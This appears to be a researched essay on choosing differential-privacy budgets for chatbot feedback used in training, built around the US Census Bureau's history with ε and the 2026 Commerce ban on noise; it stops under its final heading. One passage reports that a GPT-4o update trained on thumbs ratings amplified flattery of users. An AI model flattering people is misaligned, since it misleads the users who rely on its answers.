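# Who should decide the privacy-accuracy tradeoff for user feedback used in AI training

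## What a privacy budget is, and what a thumbs-up contains

Companies that run AI chatbots ask users to rate the answers. When a user clicks thumbs down, the company stores the rating and the surrounding conversation as possible training material for later models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the entire conversation may be used for training if a user rates a reply, even if that user has otherwise opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps a rated conversation for up to five years, unlinked from the user's ID, and may also train on it.

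Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person whose data it was trained on. Developers achieve it by adding randomness to the training, which makes the model less accurate. A number called the privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), sets the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy, and somebody has to choose it. The US Census Bureau had to make the same choice in public for the 2020 census, amid years of dispute.

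### From a click to a change in the model

A rated conversation contains a text and a vote, and either can be sensitive. Gao and Yang (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* that real prompts may disclose a person's health or identity, while the judgement on the answer may reveal private beliefs. If someone gives a thumbs-down to an even-handed answer about abortion, a reader can infer something about that person, even if the question was bland.

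A thumbs-down rates a single answer. Much of the training that follows needs preference data, meaning records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers usually collect these comparisons by having a model write two answers and asking a paid annotator or a user to pick the better one. They can also produce comparisons artificially, as Gao and Yang do, by scoring several answers to a prompt and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Alternatively, they can train directly on the single ratings.

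Either kind of data can train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people will judge an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one from the heart-shaped "Love" reactions in its chatbot. Each training example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and whether the user had left a heart. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, so the team raised the share to one in ten among its million examples. Meta then used the reward model to score new answers from the chatbot and trained the chatbot towards answers with high scores. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28% more of them. When the data are comparisons instead of single ratings, developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that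 a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). Here r is an answer's score, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Its data are triplets of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. For each triplet the training procedure compares the chatbot with a frozen earlier copy of itself, measures how much more probable the chatbot makes each answer than the copy does, and adjusts the parameters so that the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. In symbols, it minimises

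−log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where π is the probability that the chatbot gives to an answer, π_ref is the copy's probability, and β is a constant that controls how far the chatbot may drift from the copy. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, worked out what a single vote does in this calculation. Had the person voted the other way, the update from that triplet would have changed along one direction only, and the text of the prompt and answers alone determines that direction. Anyone who knew the text and could see the update could read the vote off its sign.

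OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI thought this signal had probably amplified the flattery that led it to withdraw the update within days.

### Why a trained model can reveal its training data

Outsiders see only the finished model, which is the sum of a great many individual updates. Any single record often vanishes in that sum, but training improves a model's fit to particular records, and a model with billions of parameters can fit some of them individually, without learning any general pattern. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that rare and duplicated passages are especially exposed. Preference data are also open to membership inference, an attack that establishes whether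 a given record was in the training set.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much trained models leak votes. Their attacker knows a prompt and both answers, and uses the trained model's scores to guess which answer the person preferred. Many guesses succeed because people tend to agree about good answers. To isolate the part due to memorisation, the team subtracted the success of the same attack on a model that had never seen the votes, and then subtracted the gain on fresh examples from outside the training data. The remainder was between 7 and 10 percentage points for ordinary DPO on three public datasets, and below one point for every privacy-protecting method in the comparison at ε = 0.5. The attack was simple, and the team describes it as a sanity check, so a more determined attacker might do better against the unprotected models.

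The text can leak as well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked booking assistants, which are language models that turn a conversation into a structured summary of what the user wants, such as the restaurant, time and phone number. Without any hint about the target, up to 67% of the individual values and up to 26% of the complete summaries among their best candidates were genuine training data. With part of a summary as a hint, these figures rose to 100% for values and over 70% for complete summaries in the best cases. The users' own sentences did not leak, because the bots had been trained to produce only the summaries, but the summaries repeated the users' details. A general chatbot also tends to restate what its user has told it, and DPO trains on the answers, so feedback data seems open to the same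 kind of leak, although the experiment tested much narrower systems. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models readily reproduce material from post-training, the stage at which feedback enters.

Testing a model for leaks before release gives only limited assurance, since later training can make leaks worse. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained several models further on harmless facts that contained no personal data, then probed them for e-mail addresses. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of addresses they recovered verbatim rose from 15.5% to 37.0%.

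Removing names is the older way to protect privacy, and it has often failed. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex together singled out 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US census. Film ratings are more similar to thumbs-up feedback, and researchers recovered complete viewing histories by matching ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the Internet Movie Database. A long conversation with a chatbot often contains more identifying detail than a list of films.

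### The definition

Differential privacy rests on a comparison between two training runs, one with a person's data and one without. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

M is the whole procedure that turns data into a result, here the training run. It must be random, so the same data can produce different models, and Pr is the probability over that randomness. D and D′ are neighbouring datasets that differ only in the data being protected. S can be any set of results, such as all the models that correctly complete a sentence about Anna's diagnosis. The inequality limits how much more likely such a result becomes when Anna's data are included. It also limits how much less likely the result becomes, because D and D′ can be swapped.

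The factor e^ε caps how much more likely a result can be with a person's data than without it. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so the two runs have the same distribution of results and the model can learn nothing from anybody. A result can be up to about 10% more likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. Delta (δ) is an allowance for cases in which the cap fails. It has to be very small because a procedure that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the inequality even at ε = 0. Developers therefore keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

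The usual way to meet the definition in model training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) describes how each round draws a random sample of records and computes the change to the model's parameters that would improve the fit to each one. The algorithm shrinks any change above a fixed size down to that size, adds the changes together, and adds random noise in proportion to that size. The shrinking limits what one record can contribute, and the noise makes a contribution of that size hard to detect. The noise also obscures what the model learns from all the records, which causes much of the loss in accuracy.

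The developer decides what counts as a neighbouring dataset, and that decision sets the unit of privacy. Neighbouring datasets may differ in one rating, one conversation, or everything one user ever sent, so two guarantees with the same ε can protect very different things. Jiang and colleagues protect only the vote and treat the text as public, a form of label privacy, and they state that this is insufficient when the text is sensitive. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes only kε for k records together. If a company protects each conversation at ε = 1 and a user has rated answers in eight of them, that user's overall protection may be no better than ε = 8. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *We Need a Standard*, cite a data release whose confusing description of the unit led even researchers to believe that the guarantee was weaker than its publishers claimed.

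Budgets also add up over time, a rule known as composition. If a company trains one model on a rating at ε = 1 and later trains another on the same rating at ε = 1, the combined ε is 2 for an observer with access to both models. Retraining every quarter at that rate would bring the total to 8 after two years. For DP-SGD, more refined accounting gives smaller totals than plain addition, but each further use still adds something. Any work on the finished model that doesn't use the private data again adds nothing. If the addresses in Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment had entered the model under differential privacy, the original budget would have bounded the later leakage as well.

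### What epsilon means in numbers

Suppose an observer wants to know whether one person's record was in the training data. Before examining the model, she thinks the chance is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If δ = 0, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. Jiang and colleagues prove this bound for votes, and the same use of Bayes' rule gives it for the presence of a record. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

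Both figures are worst-case limits, and most observers of most models will learn far less. The limits hold even for the most revealing possible result and for an observer with unlimited computing power who already knows every other record in the dataset. An attack on a model trained at ε = 8 may well fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out the attacker becoming nearly certain, so any confidence in the model's privacy has to come from other evidence, such as testing with known attacks.

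Differential privacy limits only how much Anna's own data can change what an observer infers about her. If nearly everyone prefers the first of two answers, the observer can still guess that Anna does too, whether or not she voted.

### Randomised response

The guarantee is easiest to check by hand in randomised response, a method from 1965 for asking people sensitive questions, which suits a thumbs vote well. In the two-coin version, each person flips the first coin in private. If it lands heads, she reports her true vote. If it lands tails, she flips the second coin and reports thumbs up for heads or thumbs down for tails. She therefore reports her true vote with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the opposite vote with probability 1/4. Any given report is at most three times as likely from a person who voted one way as from a person who voted the other way, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.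 For a different budget, a computer replaces the coins and reports the true vote with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite vote otherwise.

No single report proves anything about the person who sent it, but an analyst can still estimate the total. Suppose 10,000 people vote and 3,000 of them mean thumbs down. With the two coins, about 2,250 of those 3,000 report thumbs down, as do about 1,750 of the 7,000 satisfied users, which makes about 4,000 reports, or 40%. Because the analyst knows the probability of a flip, she can subtract the 25% that would appear even if nobody had disliked anything, divide by the difference between 3/4 and 1/4, and get (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.30. In general, if p is the probability of a true report and q is the share of reports that are thumbs down, the estimate is (q − (1 − p))/(2p − 1).

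The estimate is right on average, but the flips add random error that shrinks as more people vote. With 10,000 votes, the standard error from flipping is about 0.9 percentage points. With 100 votes, it is nearly 9 points, enough to hide most differences worth knowing about. The same privacy protection therefore reduces accuracy more when a company wants to know what a small group of users thinks than when it only wants the overall average.

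Training on flipped votes is harder than counting them. Jiang and colleagues show that the flips add a systematic error to DPO's updates, which larger batches do not average away. Their method avoids this error by adding the randomness at a later step of the calculation. Randomised response also changes only the vote, leaving the conversation exactly as the user typed it.

For the simple count, the exchange between privacy and accuracy follows directly from the formulas above:

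| ε | Ceiling on a belief that starts at 1% | Chance of reporting the true vote | Standard error from flipping, 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62.2% | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 0.96 points |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88.1% | 0.43 points |
| 4 | 36% | 98.2% | 0.14 points |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% | 0.02 points |

### Why mathematics cannot pick the number

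Moving from ε = 1 to ε = 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 2.7% to 1.6% and doubles the error. A company could keep its old precision by collecting a little over four times as many votes. These results are exact, but whether the move is worth making depends on what the company will do with the estimate and what could happen to a person whose vote or conversation was exposed. A point of accuracy has a different value in a chatbot that gives medical information than in one that writes limericks, and no theorem can convert either value into units of ε.

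There is also no settled professional default. The 12 specialists whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed agreed that anyone using differential privacy should disclose ε, δ and the unit of privacy, but they had limited consensus on the normal range for some parameters.

Cyffers objects to treating this as a flaw of differential privacy, arguing that any rigorous measure of privacy risk would meet the same difficulty because the risk depends on who receives the information and on the terms under which the person first shared it. Even the size of ε means little unless we know the setting. The ε that gives a true report three times in four when people choose between two thumbs gives a wrong one 99.92% of the time when they choose among 3,790 emoji. Getting back to three in four with the emoji takes an ε of about 9.3, which many specialists would call very weak protection.

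The objection seems right. Specialists can draw the curve between privacy and accuracy for a given set of ratings and a given use. But choosing a point on that curve means deciding how much risk to the people who clicked is acceptable for how much improvement in the model, and technical skill doesn't qualify specialists to decide that.

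## How the Census Bureau's privacy budget was set, disputed and overturned

When the US Census Bureau announced in 2018 that it was adopting differential privacy, it said that policy makers, not technologists, would choose ε, as Bureau staff recount in *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018). A committee inside the Bureau chose ε for the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Bureau, took that decision away from it by forbidding it to add any noise.

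### The legal duty and the older methods

Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, requires households to answer and the Bureau to keep their answers confidential. Section 9 bars Bureau staff from publishing anything that would let a reader identify what a particular person or business reported. It does not specify how to protect the data, and for decades the Bureau's own experts chose the methods.

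Dwork (2026), a Harvard computer scientist and one of the founders of differential privacy, describes the Census Bureau's early privacy methods in *An American privacy emergency*. The Bureau first used coarsening and suppression, or leaving figures out, which worked well enough for national totals but failed for fine local detail. From 1990 it also swapped the records of similar households between nearby areas, so a figure for one block might describe a family from the next. It kept the swapping rate secret, so data users could not work out how much error swapping caused. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* concedes that disclosure avoidance in those days "had aspects of the black arts".

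### The attack on the 2010 census

After the 2010 census, the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, most of them in tables for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, which can have just one resident. It was far more cautious with individual records, giving researchers only a 10% sample with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. The Bureau treated the two differently because it assumed that totals reveal less than the records behind them.

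The Bureau's researchers tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the individual records from the totals. Their method searches for a set of records that matches every published count. Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows two White residents and one Asian resident. A second table, for adults only, shows two White residents. A third, of sex by age, shows one child, a girl. The child must therefore be an Asian girl, even though no single table lists one.

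Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, did this for the whole country with 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. They rebuilt five facts about each person: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker using only the published tables could verify that every rebuilt record matched the Bureau's confidential file, with age grouped into 38 bands. That file already contained the swapped records, so the team also checked whether swapping had protected anyone. They looked at people in those blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the block's most common combination. For 3.4 million of them, an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity they had reported on the census form.

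In an earlier version of the experiment, the Bureau's researchers reported that an attacker with a good outside list of names could reidentify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, and that each would attach different names to the records. Others argued that the attack did no better than guessing. Neither objection holds for the people covered by the 2023 results. When an attacker can verify the records, it no longer matters that other reconstructions are possible, and guessing that a person resembles the majority on the block would be wrong for every one of the 3.4 million. Muralidhar's objection still applies to the remaining blocks, and therefore to the much larger totals that the Bureau first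 reported.

### A committee chooses the number

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy committee (DSEP), an internal body of the Bureau, was responsible for choosing ε. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* describes how DSEP had set a budget for an earlier product. A specialist drew graphs of accuracy against ε, and the committee picked a point on them. The census was harder because the Bureau would publish many tables from the same answers under one overall budget, so making one table more accurate meant making another less accurate.

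The Bureau's system for 2020, called TopDown, adds random noise to the tables at each level, from the nation down through states and counties to blocks. It then adjusts the noisy figures so that no count is negative and the blocks in a county sum to the county's total. DSEP exempted state population totals from the noise. These totals determine how many seats each state has in Congress.

The Bureau tuned the system to meet an accuracy target for the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts. In any area with at least 500 residents, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to fall within five percentage points of its enumerated share at least 95% of the time. The target matters as much as ε because it determines which figures are most accurate. A town's data could meet the target even if the figures for its third-largest group were badly off.

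*Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critical history of the project, gives the Bureau's original choice of ε as 4.2. By the spring of 2021, the Bureau had raised it to 12.2 for a set of demonstration data, which was old census data run through the new system so that users could see its effect. Users objected to the errors they found. In June 2021, DSEP set the final budget for the redistricting data at ε = 19.61, with δ at one in ten billion. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) attributes 17.14 of this to the file on persons, which leaves 2.47 for the housing data. Later publications drew on the same census answers and, by composition, added to the total, which *Escalation of Commitment* puts at 39.91.

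### What a budget of 19.61 allows

At ε = 19.61, the factor e^ε is about 328 million. Setting δ aside, an observer's belief that starts at 1% could then rise to a maximum of more than 99.9999%. At ε = 12.2, the maximum was already 99.95%. By this measure, DSEP gave up almost no guaranteed privacy when it raised the budget in 2021, because a budget of 12.2 already guaranteed very little.

Critics quoted the method's inventors to make this point. *Escalation of Commitment* cites two of them. Dwork suggested in 2011 that ε should be something like 0.01, 0.1 or at most about 1.1, and Frank McSherry said of a budget of 14 at Apple, "Anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee." JASON, a group of scientists the Bureau had commissioned to report on the matter, calculated that the published ε and δ put virtually no limit on an attacker's success.

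The Bureau responded with an experiment in which Abowd and colleagues tested the 2020 system against reconstruction. They found that it defended against the attacks that had succeeded on the 2010 data. They also concluded that suppression and stronger swapping either failed to protect people or damaged the redistricting data too much. The team included people who had built the 2020 system. Because ε was so large, the Bureau was also relying on tests with known attacks again, though the tests were good and the older methods had failed them.

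*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito et al., November 2026) showed that the Bureau had also made its guarantee look weaker than it was. The Bureau tracked its budget in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that suits the bell-shaped noise it used and has its own unit, ρ. To publish a familiar number, it converted the components of the budget to ε at that tiny δ, rounded the results and added them up. The conversion leaves out much of the protection that the original guarantee provides.

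Terada and colleagues ask instead how well an attacker could tell apart two versions of the census that differ in one person's record. The answer depends on the rate of false alarms the attacker will tolerate. The Bureau's original guarantee is as strong as plain differential privacy with ε = 4.25 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. By the paper's formulas, an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms can detect at most about 70% of true cases, whereas the published ε and δ would have allowed virtually all of them. The guarantee therefore constrained attackers, but not by much, since the limit on detection rises to about 95% at 5% false alarms.

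### Did the noise spoil the maps?

Noise does the most harm to small counts, such as those for single blocks. Electoral districts are large, but mapmakers assemble them from blocks and precincts, so the accuracy of a district's count depends on whether the errors in the smaller counts cancel out.

*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) argued that they often do not. The paper compared the demonstration data at ε = 12.2 with the published 2010 counts and found that voting precinct populations differed by about 1% on average. More seriously, the errors were biased, with racially mixed precincts tending to lose people. The paper suggested that this might be due to the Bureau's accuracy target, which emphasized the largest group in each area. TopDown's ban on negative counts is another likely source of bias. If a group has no members on a block, noise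 can raise its count but not push it below zero, so empty categories gain people on average. Because the totals above them are fixed, other categories must lose some.

The same study found that an analyst with a voter list could predict an individual's race as accurately from the noisy data as from the original. The study presented this as evidence that the noise did little for privacy. But most of that accuracy comes from surnames and the make-up of neighbourhoods, and differential privacy only limits how much a person's own census form adds to the prediction.

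Duchin, Matthews and Suwal (2022), in *Census TopDown*, reached a more reassuring result using reconstructed data for Texas. They found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerably equal populations and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which is central to cases under the Voting Rights Act.

The largest test came later, in Cianfarani and Cohen's *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024). They generated millions of state legislative plans by computer and evaluated each one twice, once with the official 2010 figures and once with figures from the 2020 system. They examined population balance and evidence for voting rights cases, and asked what would go wrong if a user ignored the noise. Problems arose mainly at sharp legal thresholds. Courts generally accept a state legislative plan if the populations of its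 largest and smallest districts differ by less than 10% of the average district population. A plan at 9.9% on the noisy figures could exceed 10% on the official ones, even though the underlying error is trivial. Mapmakers can deal with this by leaving a margin. Cianfarani and Cohen concluded that, for state legislatures, the claim that differential privacy stops states from drawing fair districts "lacks support".

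The evidence favours the Bureau on redistricting, at least for districts of that size. The 2021 study used a smaller budget than the final one, so the published data should have carried less noise than the study measured. Congressional districts must have almost exactly equal populations, which leaves no margin for noise, but census counts already contain errors that the legal standard doesn't take into account. The redistricting evidence doesn't help a planner who wants the number of small children in one village. Small places had the strongest complaint about the noise, but they would also lose the most privacy if it were removed.

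### Two lawsuits

Alabama made the claim that Cianfarani and Cohen tested. In March 2021, before DSEP had set the final budget, the state sued the Department of Commerce and the Bureau to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data. *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families, reports that 16 other states supported the suit. A district court refused the request in June, and Alabama dropped the case. The Bureau released the data in August, and states used them to draw their maps. DSEP kept the decision on the budget, and no court ruled on what ε should be.

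In a second suit, filed in Florida in September 2025, America First Legal, which the White House adviser Stephen Miller co-founded, asked a court to invalidate the 2020 results. It argued, among other things, that differential privacy had shifted congressional seats from Republican to Democratic states. Differential privacy could not have done this, because no noise was added to the state totals. The court dismissed the claim as too late without addressing that point. The group refiled the case in 2026 and has taken it to the Supreme Court, but the questions in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* are now about imputation, the Bureau's method of filling in people it failed to count, not differential privacy.

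### The order of 4 June 2026

The Bureau meanwhile expected to use noise again in 2030. A working group of its experts drew up seven principles for judging methods, published them for comment and applied them to ten candidates, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping and differential privacy. For block-level population counts, the group preferred noise with a formal privacy guarantee, and DSEP agreed. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes this process, but it has carried a notice since June 2026 that the information is no longer current.

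The reason was Department Administrative Order 216-26, which the Secretary of Commerce signed and which took effect on 4 June. The text, published as the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), is short. It applies to everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis disseminate, and it sorts methods of protection into three categories:

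- Noise infusion covers methods that modify a dataset by adding random values to certain entries. The agencies may not use it for any statistical product.
- Coarsening covers rounding, grouping and publishing ranges. This is the preferred method for all products.
- Suppression means expressly redacting values. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

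The order also requires the directors of both agencies and the department's lawyers to evaluate the laws that apply to each product individually before its release. Commerce reasoned that the statutes differ in how much protection they require. The order also says that the policy must not conflict with any law. This could allow the Bureau to add noise if it had no other way to satisfy Title 13, but it can nearly always withhold the figure instead. The redistricting data are the most likely exception, because a separate provision of Title 13 has the Bureau produce them for the states.

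Officials then had to decide what counted as noise. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12 that clears each release, issued its rules on 31 July. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the rules forbid swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as the final protection for a published product. The ban therefore extends beyond differential privacy to methods the Bureau had used for decades. Probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a figure goes up or down, is still allowed outside the 2030 census, but DSEP, the committee that set ε in 2021, must approve it for each product.

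Commerce's order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment, as Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes. Dwork maintains that this bypassed legally required procedures. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, accept that such orders are internal directives and exempt from the usual notice and comment, but report that many statisticians thought an order inadequate for so large a change. Other proposed changes for 2030, including a citizenship question, did get a public comment period, with a deadline of 13 October (Hardy, *Counted*, 2026).

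### Commerce's reasons and the objections

The order gives no reason for preferring coarsening to noise. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, later said that the "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not respond when a reporter asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report. At a statistical conference in August, the Bureau's leaders said that noise is hard to explain to data users and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it. George Cook, the acting director, said the order meant that the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected".

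This argument is reasonable, because a blank cell or a range shows readers that something is missing, while a noisy count looks as exact as a true one. A town clerk who knows that 14 people live on a street but reads a count of 11 may well stop trusting the census. But under differential privacy the Bureau can publish the distribution of the noise, which lets analysts calculate the likely error. It could never do this with swapping. Coarsening also causes errors, since rounding a count of 14 to the nearest ten always changes it by four. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and notes that even critics of the 2020 system worry about the order.

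Much of the disagreement is about what accuracy means. Commerce considers a figure accurate if nobody has altered it. Data users want to get as close as they can to the truth about a particular neighbourhood, and a noisy figure for that neighbourhood may get them closer than an unaltered one for the whole county.

John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that coarsening "is guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". Asked whether some political mapmakers might find the resulting redistricting data unusable, he said he was "pretty sure most would". The Bureau's leaders cautioned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level data for only some areas, Jarosz and colleagues report. North Carolina officials expect the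 heaviest losses in small places. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, notes that 59% of the state's incorporated municipalities have 2,500 or fewer residents.

Dwork argues that coarsening can also fail to protect people. Her example is a county with a northern and a southern town, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The northern brewery and the southern bottling company are publicly owned. To avoid revealing a figure for any single business, the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two at a time. In an illustration with invented numbers, the two southern businesses employ 27 people, the two breweries 35, and the two publicly owned businesses 32. Adding the last two totals counts the northern brewery twice and each southern business once. Subtracting the 27 southern employees leaves 40, so the northern brewery has 20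 employees. The 2010 reconstruction combined published totals in the same way on a larger scale. To prevent this, the Bureau must publish fewer totals or blur them further, and it must foresee every combination an attacker might try.

Dwork and her co-signers believe the motive was political. They cite the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship status from the census. Officials at the August conference denied any political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). No published document establishes that Commerce acted for the reason the group gave.

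### Delays, and the position in December 2026

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey (ACS), the Bureau's yearly survey of topics including income, housing and health insurance. On 4 August the Bureau announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates, which usually appear in September, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce in September to urge a timely release. The estimates came out on 29 October (Census Bureau, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates*, 2026). Areas still needed at least 65,000 residents to appear in the main tables (Census Bureau bulletin, 2026).

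Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates, which combine five years of answers and normally appear in December. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a January 2027 release. Four of the five years in that release will come from data protected under the old rules. That share will fall each year until the 2029 estimates, the first to comply fully with the new rules. The loss of local detail may therefore be gradual, and data users will find it hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the survey.

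Accounts of how much data will disappear conflict. Hart, who attended the August session, was assured that the Bureau would not discontinue any product. Talking Points Memo, using other attendees' notes, reported that officials had confirmed the loss of entire datasets. Both may be partly right, since a series can continue under its old name with far fewer tables. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups.

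The Bureau still adds noise to one set of statistics, those on jobs and employers. These statistics use unemployment insurance records that the states supply voluntarily, and about a dozen states had made noise a condition of their agreements. The Bureau will keep adding it until the parties revise those agreements.

For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish demonstration data in mid-2027 and make its main decisions in 2028. A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but by then the Bureau would have designed a system without noise and would have little time to return to the old one. As of December 2026, the ban is still in force, and the Secretary of Commerce has the decision-making authority that DSEP had in 2021.

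### From census forms to feedback data

Title 13 is strict about confidentiality, but it does not specify a privacy budget, ε. The Bureau's leaders say that their interpretation of the law has not changed, so by their account the same duty of confidentiality has allowed both a budget of 19.61 and a ban on budgets. A company's promise to keep its users' feedback confidential does not determine ε either. The company also has no equivalent of section 9, a law written specifically for its kind of data that would force it to act when its own researchers find a leak.

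Answering the census is compulsory, so the Bureau has a special responsibility to people who can't protect themselves by staying silent. Clicking thumbs down on an AI's answer is voluntary, but this weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because a click can hand over the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Voluntary feedback also gives a company a practical reason to care about privacy. Users who distrust the company will stop rating answers, probably starting with those who have sensitive questions, so weak protection can make the model less accurate for the people it exposes.

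The greatest difference is that outsiders can check far more of the Bureau's work than a chatbot company's. The Bureau publishes its results, so anybody could compare the demonstration data with the published 2010 counts, draw a million maps from each, and challenge the Bureau in court. A chatbot company publishes at most a model. Only its own staff can see the ratings or train a second model without noise for comparison, so critics can't show that ε is too small or too large without the company's help. The company would also be choosing the privacy budget while profiting from accuracy. Accurate census data mostly benefits the communities that supplied the answers, through political representation and public money, whereas users who rate a chatbot share the gains with the company.

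Coarsening has no close equivalent for this kind of training. A company could reduce its feedback to counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by topic, which would be enough for some purposes. But a reward model or DPO learns from the words of individual conversations, which can't be rounded the way counts can. A company that rejects noise would have to remove conversations or edit out their sensitive parts, with no guarantee about what the remaining text could reveal.

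A company would face two of the Bureau's difficulties in much the same form. The first is that DSEP's target favoured the largest group in each area. A company that tunes its noise until average user satisfaction recovers would be making a similar choice, because the model could still get worse for people who write in a less common language. The second is that a committee's superiors can overrule it. DSEP's plan for 2030 had years of research behind it, but one order from above displaced it. States that had written noise into their data agreements kept the noise, and a hospital or school that supplies feedback to an AI company could similarly ask for a maximum ε in its contract.

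## What AI companies do with ratings and conversations now

AI companies decide how strongly to protect feedback data. Users decide only whether to contribute any, and at several companies, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down overrides an earlier opt-out. The OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta policies and help pages compared below give no ε, δ or unit of privacy for models trained on chats or ratings, although some technology companies publish privacy budgets for other products. A company could be using differential privacy without announcing it, but its users would have no published figure to hold the company accountable to.

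| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | Opt-out | Effect of a rating | Retention of feedback | What the company removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A ChatGPT setting or the privacy portal | Allows training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No period given | Some personal information, by unspecified "steps" |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user declines | A privacy setting | Allows training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Up to five years | The link to the user ID, and some sensitive data |
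| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Turning off "Keep activity", which also stops the chat history | Allows use of the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even after an opt-out | Up to three years | The link to the Google account |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route in the US; available in the EU | Allows use of the feedback to improve its AI | No period given | "Certain data", by de-identification |

### Defaults and opt-outs

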